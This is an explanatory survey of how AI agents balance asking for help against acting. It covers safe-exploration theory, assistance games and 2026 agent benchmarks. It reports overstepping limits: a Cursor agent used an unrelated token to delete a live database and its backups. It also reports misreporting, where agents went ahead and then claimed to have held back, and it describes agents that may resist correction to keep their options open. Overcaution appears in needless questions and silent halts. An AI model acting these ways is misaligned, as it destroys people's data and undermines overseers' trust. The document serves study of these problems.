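An agent that studies everything before it acts will learn a lot that it never needs, some of it useful for doing harm. The main alternative is to let the agent start work on what it already understands, and ask a mentor or hold back when it meets something unfamiliar. This avoids Potapov and Rodionov's objection that nobody can finish a model of the world before the agent acts in it.

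A mentor can also solve problems that the agent can't solve by watching. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent could never work out which untried action was safe, but one answer from someone who knew would be enough. Several researchers have proved that an agent with such help can learn in a world with traps. Their methods differ in when the agent asks for help and what the mentor must be like.

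### Asking until an action is known to be safe

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that can, at each step, either act or delegate to an advisor. When it delegates, the advisor acts in its place, and the agent sees what the advisor did and what happened next.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state. It doesn't have to be good at the task, and if there were no traps, an advisor that acted at random would qualify.

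The agent regularly picks one hypothesis at random, favoring the more probable ones, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It drops hypotheses that have become very improbable. Since the advisor avoids traps, any action the advisor might take is safe. So before each action, the agent checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action in the current state. If so, the agent acts, and if not, it delegates to the advisor.

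Suppose the agent at the chemical plant has two hypotheses. The first is that the left valve relieves pressure and the operator only ever turns that valve. The second is that the same is true of the right valve. Neither valve passes the test, so the agent delegates to the operator. The operator turns the left valve, which rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent can turn the left valve itself from then on.

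The guarantee depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If it plans about *H* steps ahead, its regret grows no faster than *H*^(3/4) and the number of delegations grows as about *H*^(1/4), ignoring constants. For 10,000 steps, that gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations. But the constants can be very large. The limit on regret also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so 100 hypotheses multiply it by 1,000. Even ignoring the other constants, the limit would then be uninformative unless the agent planned more than a trillion steps ahead. A real agent might do far better than this worst case, but Kosoy's proof doesn't show that it would.

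### Asking when there is more to learn

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, considers every environment a computer could simulate, rather than needing a short list of hypotheses. It is more likely to hand control to its mentor when it expects to learn more by doing so. Like the knowledge-seeking agents described earlier, it measures learning by the expected change in its posterior.

Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the world, and about the mentor's own policy, if the mentor took over for one step, two steps, and so on. It combines these estimates into the probability that it hands control to the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward.

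In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The probability falls because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. If it stayed above some fixed level, Mentee would eventually have to learn more than there is to know. Once the mentor has almost nothing left to teach it, Mentee can accurately predict the results of the mentor's policy and of its own. If the mentor's policy would earn more, Mentee will predict this and change its own policy.

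The mentor does not need to be an expert. In the simulated grid described earlier, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps and collected more reward than the mentor did.

Some other designs let a person watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues agree that this would be better if the person could always recognize the danger. But they think that in a complex environment, a mentor might never carry out a disastrous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might still not recognize the danger when the agent tries it. Having the mentor do the exploring avoids relying on the mentor to recognize such dangers.

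However, Mentee is safe only while it explores. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself while following the policy it believes is best, if it has learned the wrong lesson from its experience. The proof also doesn't establish how many questions Mentee will ask before it matches its mentor.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues give figures for both the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks, even when it may never see exactly the same state twice. Their agent treats each state as a point in *n*-dimensional space, as Liaw and Plaut's abstaining agent does, and uses distance to judge how familiar the state is.

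In each new state, the agent's default policy proposes an action by predicting what the mentor would do, based on the mentor's earlier answers. Among the states where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, the agent then finds the nearest one where the mentor chose that same action. If that state is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. It also occasionally asks at random, and uses the answers to improve its default policy.

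"Close enough" means within a threshold ε that depends on the number of dimensions *n* and the total number of steps *T*:

ε = *T*^(−1/(*n*+1))

The guarantee assumes that similar situations have similar answers. If the agent uses the mentor's answer from one state in another, the added chance of disaster must be at most some number *L* times the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues call this "local generalization". The agent does not need to know *L*.

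Suppose there is one dimension, *T* is 10,000 and *L* is 1. The threshold is then 0.01, so a wrong action in a familiar state adds at most one percentage point to the chance of disaster. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the default policy makes about ten such mistakes, adding about ten percentage points in total. If the planned run is a million steps, the threshold is 0.001, and about 32 mistakes add only about three percentage points in total. The total risk falls as the planned run gets longer because the agent applies a stricter test of familiarity from the start.

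The agent's regret and the number of its questions both grow as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Dimensions | Threshold for 10,000 steps | Regret or questions in 10,000 steps | Regret or questions in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 (10%) | 32,000 (3%) |
| 10 | 0.43 | 6,600 (66%) | 530,000 (53%) |
| 100 | 0.91 | 9,600 (96%) | 930,000 (93%) |

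The percentages eventually fall to zero in any number of dimensions, so the agent becomes self-sufficient. But halving them takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten, because the agent needs an answer near every place it might go, and the number of places rises quickly with the number of dimensions. Points spaced 0.1 apart cover a line of length 1 with about ten points, a square with about 100, and a ten-dimensional cube with about ten billion.

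Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent starts with no knowledge. They suggest that if it started with existing data, it would not have to ask questions across the whole space, which could improve the results considerably. An agent could therefore study first so that it needs to ask fewer questions, and still ask when it meets something its studies did not prepare it for.

### What the guarantees need

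The mentor must be good and must also behave in a pattern simple enough for the agent to learn. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help less and less often will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one and similar situations have similar answers.

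The agent also needs a reliable way to measure similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped above 3 mm, an agent that compared only size would wrongly treat the two spots as alike. It would need a measure that treated them as very different, which either someone who knew about the jump would have to design or the agent would have to learn. The proof assumes that the agent measures similarity perfectly, but Plaut and colleagues say that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem.

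Mentors can also make mistakes. Plaut and colleagues measure their agent's regret against its mentor's performance, so an agent that copies a reckless mentor can have zero regret. In Kosoy's method, an advisor's mistake can mislead the agent as well as cause immediate damage. If an operator once turns the wrong valve and the plant survives, the agent may rule out the true hypothesis and conclude that the valve is safe to turn.

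Answering the agent's questions is also a lot of work. If each answer takes a minute, 1,000 questions take about 17 hours and 6,600 take 110 hours. A person who has to answer that many may become careless, and the agent will learn from the careless answers too.

An agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, some of which will also be unfamiliar to its mentor. An experienced surgeon can help an AI surgeon with a rare condition, but may know no more than the AI does about a reaction to a new drug. The mentor must also answer in time. If a self-driving car going 30 meters per second asks its backup driver to take over, and the driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, the car will travel 150 meters in that time. It needs something safe to do in the meantime, and even slowing down may be dangerous if a truck is close behind.

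### Learning what people want during the task

The agents above mainly learn which actions are safe. An agent can also learn what people want while it works, instead of finding out everything first. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL, drawing on a comparison he had published with colleagues.

In what Shah calls reward learning, one part of the system works out what people want, and another part then tries to achieve it. In assistance, a single policy does both. The agent assumes that only the human knows the true objective, and it tries to achieve that objective from the start. It asks a question when it expects the answer to help.

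In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her to ask. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistive robot makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. A reward-learning robot can't plan this way because it has to finish learning what she wants before it starts to bake. If the crust takes an hour and Alice comes home in an hour, the reward-learning robot will finish the pie an hour later than the assistive robot.

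An assistive agent can also ask only the questions that matter for what it is about to do. To bake the pie, the robot needs to know which filling Alice likes but not how she wants her books arranged. A robot that had to learn all her preferences first might ask hundreds of questions about things that never came up. Alice would also have to predict what she would want in unfamiliar situations, and people often find such questions easier to answer once they are in the situation.

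Shah and his colleagues showed that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance, in which all communication comes before any action. An ideal agent can't do better under this restriction, since an unrestricted agent could still choose to ask everything first. But the restriction may make a flawed agent safer, since an agent already pursuing a goal may manipulate what it learns about that goal, as Armstrong warned. As in the off-switch game, an assistive agent may also stop deferring to people once it is sure of what they want.

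### Keeping options open

An agent that expects to learn more about its objective has a reason to avoid actions it might regret. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study an assistance game in which the agent learns nothing about its objective until the human reveals it in full at some later time. They compare the agent to an Uber driver without a passenger, who should wait somewhere convenient for many possible trips.

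If the human has a fixed probability *p* of revealing the objective at each step, the agent should act as if each state *s* had this reward:

*R*′(*s*) = (1 − *p*) × (average reward in *s*) + *p* × (average value of the best future from *s*)

The averages cover all the objectives the human might have. The first part rewards the agent for doing well according to its current guess, and the second rewards it for being able to do well whatever the objective turns out to be.

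Suppose a robot is tidying a desk and can throw away some old papers or stack them. Throwing them away has an average reward of 1 and stacking them 0.8, because most people would like an empty desk. But the best future is worth 10 on average if the robot keeps the papers and only 5 if it throws them away. If *p*, the chance of hearing from its owner at each step, is 10%, throwing them away scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 and stacking them scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.72, so the robot should stack them. If *p* is 1%, throwing them away scores 1.04 and stacking them about 0.89, so it should throw them away. The robot therefore does less to keep its options open when it expects a long wait to hear from its owner.

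This approach can go wrong because the formula rewards the robot for preserving its own options, while the owner of the desk wants it to preserve hers. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares its surroundings with people may keep its options open by preventing them from correcting it. It may also go somewhere that people can't easily reach.

### Assistance games in practice

For years, researchers had tested assistance games only on very small problems, typically with about ten possible objectives or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a much larger problem based on the building game Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a human build a house without seeing the human's plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect change.

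A standard training method, PPO, produced assistants that hardly helped. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is because the assistant had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time, from very noisy rewards. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. It trains a neural network to predict the human's next actions and the reward for each change, then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. The assistant still acts while it is uncertain, rather than learning the whole plan before building.

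Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated human and houses that had not appeared in training:

| | Share of house completed | Actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| Best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also reduced the number of actions real people needed. They rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant and considerably more helpful than an AI trained to imitate people. It learned to dig out a foundation after watching someone mark the outline. In one case, it built some walls a block too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

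These results show that an AI can be useful before it knows exactly what someone wants and can learn from corrections while it works. But a misplaced block is easy to remove, so the game does not test whether the assistant would avoid a mistake it can't undo. The training program also had the plan for each practice house and could score every block, whereas nobody has a complete plan of what people want from an AI in daily life. An assistant trained with a simulated human may also misunderstand people who behave differently.

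A year later, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave a mathematical guarantee for a setting in which a human and an assistant play the same game many times. In each round, the human has a preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both receive the same reward. They have to develop a shared code so that the assistant can tell from the human's action what the human wants.

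Even a small game has a huge number of possible codes. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that avoid checking them all. With these algorithms, the players earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over *T* rounds, minus an amount that grows as *T*^(3/4). If they agree on some of the code in advance, that amount grows only as the square root of *T*. Suppose the best pair would earn 8,000 over 10,000 rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the players are guaranteed about 4,057 (5,057 − 1,000) without the agreement and about 4,957 (5,057 − 100) with it.

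Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a 63% share in every such game, unless a widely held belief about computational difficulty is false. Some games may be much easier.

The guarantee applies to an easier setting than the one that worries safety researchers. Nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the players have learned, so there are no traps. The human must also follow a demanding learning algorithm. People's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

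### Planning for the worst

An uncertain agent can still act cautiously by assuming the worst. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that considers only its most probable hypotheses, taking enough of them that their probabilities add up to a set level, such as 99%. It works out how each policy would do under the hypothesis that is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy with the best of these results. It can also let a mentor act instead. Cohen and Hutter proved that, under certain assumptions, a pessimistic enough agent will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, so its designers don't have to list every possible disaster.

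A pessimistic agent becomes less cautious as it learns. The earlier software update has a 5% chance of losing 100, and an ordinary agent that could not test it would install it. A pessimistic agent with a level of 99% has to consider the harmful case, so it expects to lose 100 and refuses or asks. After one "safe" test, the chance of harm falls to about 0.6%. The harmless case alone now covers more than 99%, so the agent installs the update.

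The level doesn't depend on how bad the neglected possibilities are. After a "safe" test result, the agent would install the update even if a harmful update would lose a million, and installing would therefore lose more than 5,000 on average. Designers could raise the level to 99.99%, but an agent that considers nearly every possibility may find one in which every available action is disastrous. It would then be stuck, like the robot that froze in a crowd, and its owners might replace it with a less careful system. Pessimism also can't protect against a danger that the agent's hypotheses leave out.

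Plaut and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind mostly dealt with safety alone, and that its guarantees about reward use the lenient standard, under which even an agent in Hell counts as successful.

### Small steps that people can undo

An agent can also limit the damage from its mistakes by taking small, reversible steps. For example, it might move a folder to an archive before deleting it, or install an update on a few machines before the rest. Cohen and colleagues list exploration methods of this type, in which the agent takes only actions that will probably let it return to its current state, or that will probably lead to states like those it has seen.

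Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and an update would crash 20% of them. If the agent first installs it on ten machines, it has an 89% chance of seeing at least one crash, and it breaks about two machines on average instead of 200. But if the update would crash only 1% of the machines, the agent has less than a 10% chance of noticing the problem. It also won't notice a fault that appears only at the end of the year unless it waits that long. And it must already know something about the world to tell which steps it can reverse, such as deleting a folder that has been archived, and which it can't, such as sending an email that someone then reads.

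Turner and other colleagues had earlier developed a way to discourage large changes without listing them. The method, called attainable utility preservation, gives the agent several extra goals, often chosen at random. It subtracts a penalty if an action changes how well the agent could achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing:

reward − λ × average of |*Q*(action) − *Q*(nothing)|

Here *Q* measures how well the agent could achieve one of the extra goals afterwards, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If an action changes *Q* by 2, 0 and 4 for three goals, the average change is 2, so with λ at 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent loses points whether it becomes more or less able to achieve the goals, so it has less reason to gather power. Turner and colleagues report that agents trained this way avoid irreversible changes while still doing their tasks. But the penalty only measures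 changes in the agent's own abilities, so the agent isn't penalized for reading someone's private messages if those abilities stay the same.

Small risks can also add up. If each step has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 steps is about 63%, so Plaut and colleagues require the total added risk to approach zero, not just the average risk per step. Steps that are harmless on their own can do damage together. If an agent deletes two of three backups, the data can still be restored from the third. If it then deletes the third, only the original is left, and the data will be lost if that disk fails.

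A rule that compares each step only with the one before it can miss such a decline. If an agent may use 1% of what remains of a reserve at each step, only about 37% of the reserve will be left after 100 steps. Designers can instead limit the total change since the start of the task. With a 5% limit, the agent would have to stop and ask after about five steps. But several agents could each stay within their own limits and still use up the reserve together, unless someone tracks their combined use.

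## Do today's AI agents act too early or wait too long?

On April 24, 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and recent backups with a single command. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a version of the system for testing.

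According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was not what the system expected. It tried to fix the problem without asking for help, by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion required a token, a code that authorizes commands, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

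The agent needed to check whether the volume held anything besides test data. It held the live database. Railway also stored each volume's backups inside the volume, so the command deleted those too, and the newest remaining copy was three months old. The deletion took effect immediately because the agent sent it through Railway's programming interface. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, a customer who deleted the same volume on Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it.

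The agent could have looked up which environments used the volume, read Railway's documentation or asked someone. Suppose asking would have delayed the task by ten minutes. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports about 30 hours of chaos, or 1,800 minutes. Asking was therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a disaster was above 1 in 180. This calculation leaves out the harm to PocketOS's customers. The agent did gather some information, but it was looking for a way to delete the volume and apparently never checked what the deletion would destroy.

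Broad permissions made the mistake possible. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and its founder, Jer Crane, says in a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* that the company had no idea the token could also delete data. Railway's interface required no confirmation. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that it treated the request like any other with a valid token. The agent's instructions reportedly prohibited destructive commands without the user's approval, but nothing outside the agent enforced them. Railway now gives customers 48 hours to undo any deletion, so they could reverse the same mistake within that time however little the agent knew.

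When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it reportedly wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this reply a written confession in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. But a language model can write a convincing account of its reasons whether or not they led to the action, so the reply is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. Railway confirmed the request, so the deletion itself is not in doubt.

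PocketOS first restored its three-month-old backup and started rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database. Other owners have been less lucky. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September an agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

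In experiments, current agents often act too early when they have tools and a job to finish, and often ask too many questions when the prompt lists asking among the possible answers. News reports can't show which mistake is more common, because an agent that asks an unnecessary question does not make the news.

### Failing to hold back

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In the other, a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools means it should refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Deciding at random whether to act would score at most 25% on average.

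The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models succeeded in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted, but in only 59.1% of those where they should have held back. An agent can also fail a task in the first group because the task is hard, so not all of those failures were due to excessive caution.

Models with similar scores can behave differently. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash was at the other extreme, with 91.7% for acting and 43.6% for holding back.

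When the agents should have held back, their runs ended in four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Took no harmful action, but did not refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last two rows show premature action, which occurred in 22.3% of runs. In one task, seven models canceled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to send $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account held too little money. The silent halts in the second row do no direct damage, but the user may not know that the agent has stopped or why.

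Many of these agents already had the information they needed. In tasks where a problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the agents that failed to hold back had seen the warning sign in a tool's output and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 similarly explained away evidence that its targets were real. Studying longer before acting would not help an agent that ignores what it finds.

The agents were also no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it required only a report, though an agent that weighed the possible harm should have been. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the first group and 61.8% of the second. The agents seem to notice that they can't do something more readily than that they shouldn't. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool, with 67% of pairs correct, and worst when two sources of evidence conflicted, with 28%.

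More skilled models were not reliably better at holding back. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at it than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. The study dates from May 2026, so it does not cover the strongest current models, but its results give little reason to expect that better task-solving alone has fixed the problem.

### Asking when the answer would not matter

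Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, found the opposite mistake. In one of their four kinds of puzzle, an agent helps a group choose an apartment without knowing which of two options one member prefers. If the same apartment is best either way, the agent should choose it. If the best apartment depends on the member's preference, the agent should ask. If no apartment meets the group's budget and commute limits, asking about preferences won't help, so the agent should propose the least disruptive allowed change to the limits.

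The rule has a simple mathematical form. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two preferences that the member might have, and Γ(*p*) the set of acceptable choices if the preference is *p*. The agent should act without asking if the two sets overlap:

Γ(*p*₁) ∩ Γ(*p*₂) ≠ ∅

If the apartments on Oak Street and Elm Street are acceptable under the first preference, and those on Elm Street and Pine Street are acceptable under the second, the agent should choose Elm Street because it is acceptable under both. Learning which preference applies would not improve the choice.

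The main test had 4,320 puzzles, and the agent could act at once in half of them. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of the puzzles. It made 321 errors, 303 of them in puzzles where it could have acted at once, so it was wrong in about 14% of those puzzles and less than 1% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them in puzzles where it could have acted at once, for error rates of about 22% and 4%.

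Some of the needless questions came from how the researchers had asked for an answer. On half of the puzzles, they also tested a prompt that specified exactly what a reply should contain, which raised Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 85.7% to 90.6%. Accuracy rose to 94.2% when the model also had to give evidence, such as the best choice under each possible preference. With the same changes, GPT-6 Astra improved from 92.6% to 94.6% and then 97.6%. Giving evidence may have helped because writing out the choices makes a model check whether the answer to a question would change anything. Reminding the models that they could ask or propose a change made little difference.

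Gemini 3.1 Pro made both kinds of mistake. It failed to hold back in about a third of the relevant tasks in AgentAbstain, but often intervened needlessly in the puzzles where the group's objective was unclear. This could be because AgentAbstain gives the agent tools and a job to finish, while the puzzles ask for a single reply and list asking a question as an option. Needless questions in the puzzles also hold up no real work, so the error rates do not measure how much delay such questions would cause in practice.

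### When the question comes too late

An agent that should ask for missing information must also decide when to ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 tasks that each lacked a piece of information and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. They measured each point as a percentage of the steps the agent normally takes with full information from the start. They also ran each task with full information and without ever supplying the missing piece. The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment isolated the effect of when the information arrived.

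The results below are the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the information arrived | Unclear goal, short tool-use tasks | Unknown data source, short tool-use tasks | Unclear goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
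| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the short tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 70%, learning it no longer helped. Information about the data source was less valuable at first but lost its value more slowly.

Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple limit. Let VOI(*t*) be the value of getting the information at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) the share of the agent's steps so far that depended on it:

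VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

Suppose an agent is writing a quarterly report and does not know whether the user means calendar or fiscal quarters. Knowing at the start would raise its chance of success by 40 percentage points. If 75% of its steps so far have relied on a wrong guess, learning which one the user means can now add at most 10 points.

This limit assumes that the agent can't undo its earlier steps. It usually can in code repair, which may be why late answers remained useful there. The study's detailed results do not support the claim in its summary that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. In code repair, information that arrived 90% of the way through still raised success for every kind of gap. The clearest drop in the table, from 33% to 25%, is a difference of two or three cases out of about 30.

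In a separate test, the researchers gave three models 100 sessions each of simulated office tasks with missing information and let them decide whether to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task was missing information, so GPT-5.2's clearer fault was asking late, although the researchers describe it as asking too often. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer sessions (3% compared with 11%), though the two models may differ in other ways that matter more.

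An agent can start work before it has learned everything, because it needs different kinds of information at different times. If it asks about its goal in the first few steps, it gets most of the benefit of full information, and it can leave some other questions until it reaches the part of the work they concern. But the experiment measured whether the agent finished its task, and a late answer is far worse if an earlier step was irreversible.

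### Vague requests and hard tasks

An agent can be unsure because a task is hard or because the request is vague, and a single confidence score doesn't distinguish the two. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) asked agents to rate, at each step, both their confidence that the next action would help and their uncertainty about what the user wanted. The uncertainty score ranged from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one with critical details missing. If it reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification.

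Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. A request for a black leather bag, for example, might become a request for a bag. The main measure, F1, combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that were necessary, with recall, the share of vague requests on which it asked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

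GLM-4.7 had an F1 of 0.76 on the shopping tasks with two numbers (precision 0.69, recall 0.83), compared with 0.41 with a single confidence score. Adding the second number raised F1 by about 0.28 on average across the models.

The individual models still made both kinds of error. GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten of the vague shopping requests, so it mostly acted too early. DeepSeek V3.2 noticed 93% of the vague household requests, but about four in ten of its questions were unnecessary. Its success rate on those tasks fell from 54.0% to 22.9%, even though it received the full request whenever it asked about a vague one.

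Across all the tests, including some with no vague requests, average success fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%. A difference this small could be chance, but GPT-5.1's success fell further on a set of realistic website tasks, from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that some agents spent so much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear that they gave little thought to what to do next. Deliberating about whether to ask can therefore hinder the work even if the agent never asks. The models were also consistently overconfident, so a stopping rule based on their own confidence scores would let them act too soon.

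### When information has a price

In the tests so far, the agents gave up little or nothing to get information. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) introduced a trade-off. Their agents explored a grid, collected three keys and left through a door. They could see only a small area around them, and what they saw was sometimes wrong. They could spend energy to scan a wider area or reveal hidden squares, but with less energy their moves were more likely to fail. Some squares followed secret rules, and the agents could discover what those squares did only by trying them.

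Most of the models scanned and measured early, then mainly moved, so in effect they chose a short learn-first stage without being told to. GPT-5 mini investigated the most at the start. On the smallest grid, it won only 34% of its games, compared with 48% for GPT-5.2, but its wins took 23 steps on average, compared with 35 for GPT-5.2. On the largest grid, GPT-5 mini won 30% and GPT-5.2 won 26%, and GPT-5 mini's wins took about half as many steps as GPT-5.2's.

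Qwen3 acted too early. It spent much of its energy trying unknown squares, hardly scanned at all, and won one of its 150 games. But this does not prove that looking first causes success, because the models also differ in general ability. To test that, someone would have to vary how much the same model investigates. The step counts also leave out lost games, so they may make a model look better than it is if it wins only when the route is short.

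Medical diagnosis gives a stronger example of how gathering information can help. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which starts with a brief description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis.

One language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor ranks the possible diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. The others look for evidence against the leading theory, object to expensive tests that would reveal little, and check the panel's work. After each result, the panel asks another question, orders another test or commits to a diagnosis.

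Each visit and test had a price, so the researchers could compare spending as well as accuracy. The panel correctly diagnosed about 80% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for physicians, who could not use outside resources. The panel spent about 20% less than the physicians and about 70% less than the same language model working alone, which was nearly as accurate. The extra information the model bought on its own did not make it more accurate, so choosing the right tests mattered more than ordering many.

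MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians does not measure how much good questions helped, because the system may also have had more knowledge of rare diseases. In the simulation, software supplies each test result, the patient does not get sicker in the meantime, and a wrong diagnosis hurts nobody. A real patient with a severe infection might die while a careful doctor waited for one more result, and some tests, such as biopsies, can themselves cause harm.

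### What nobody has compared

In most of these studies, the agent lacks a detail that a user could supply in a sentence, such as the color of a bag or the meaning of "quarter". None of them tests an agent that has misunderstood what people value. Such an agent might see nothing unclear in its instructions and so have no reason to ask. Some of AgentAbstain's tasks come closer to testing this because they require the agent to recognize that an action is too risky to take without approval, though the harm would usually be obvious to anyone who thought about it.

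The studies also provide little evidence about irreversible harm. Most count completed tasks or correct decisions. AgentAbstain records whether an agent took an action it should have withheld, but its score treats a canceled flight and a $5 million transfer as equal failures. An agent could improve its score by avoiding many small mistakes even if it made a few additional disastrous ones.

None of the studies compares, at equal cost, a learn-first policy with one that mixes learning and acting. Gulati and colleagues come closest, since they gave the same models the same information at different times, but the models did not have to pay or search for it. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka charged for information but let each model choose its own approach.

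A fair comparison would give two copies of one model the same tasks, with the same limits on steps and questions. One copy would have to finish investigating before it changed anything, while the other could investigate and act in any order. Some tasks should contain traps the agent could find by looking, others should contain traps it could learn about only by asking, and in a third group damage should build up while the agent waits. The researchers would count permanent damage separately from unfinished work.

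Such an experiment would have to be large, because disasters are rare. If one policy destroyed data in 1% of its runs and the other in 0.5%, the researchers would need roughly 4,700 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AgentAbstain ran each model once on each of its 263 tasks that called for holding back.
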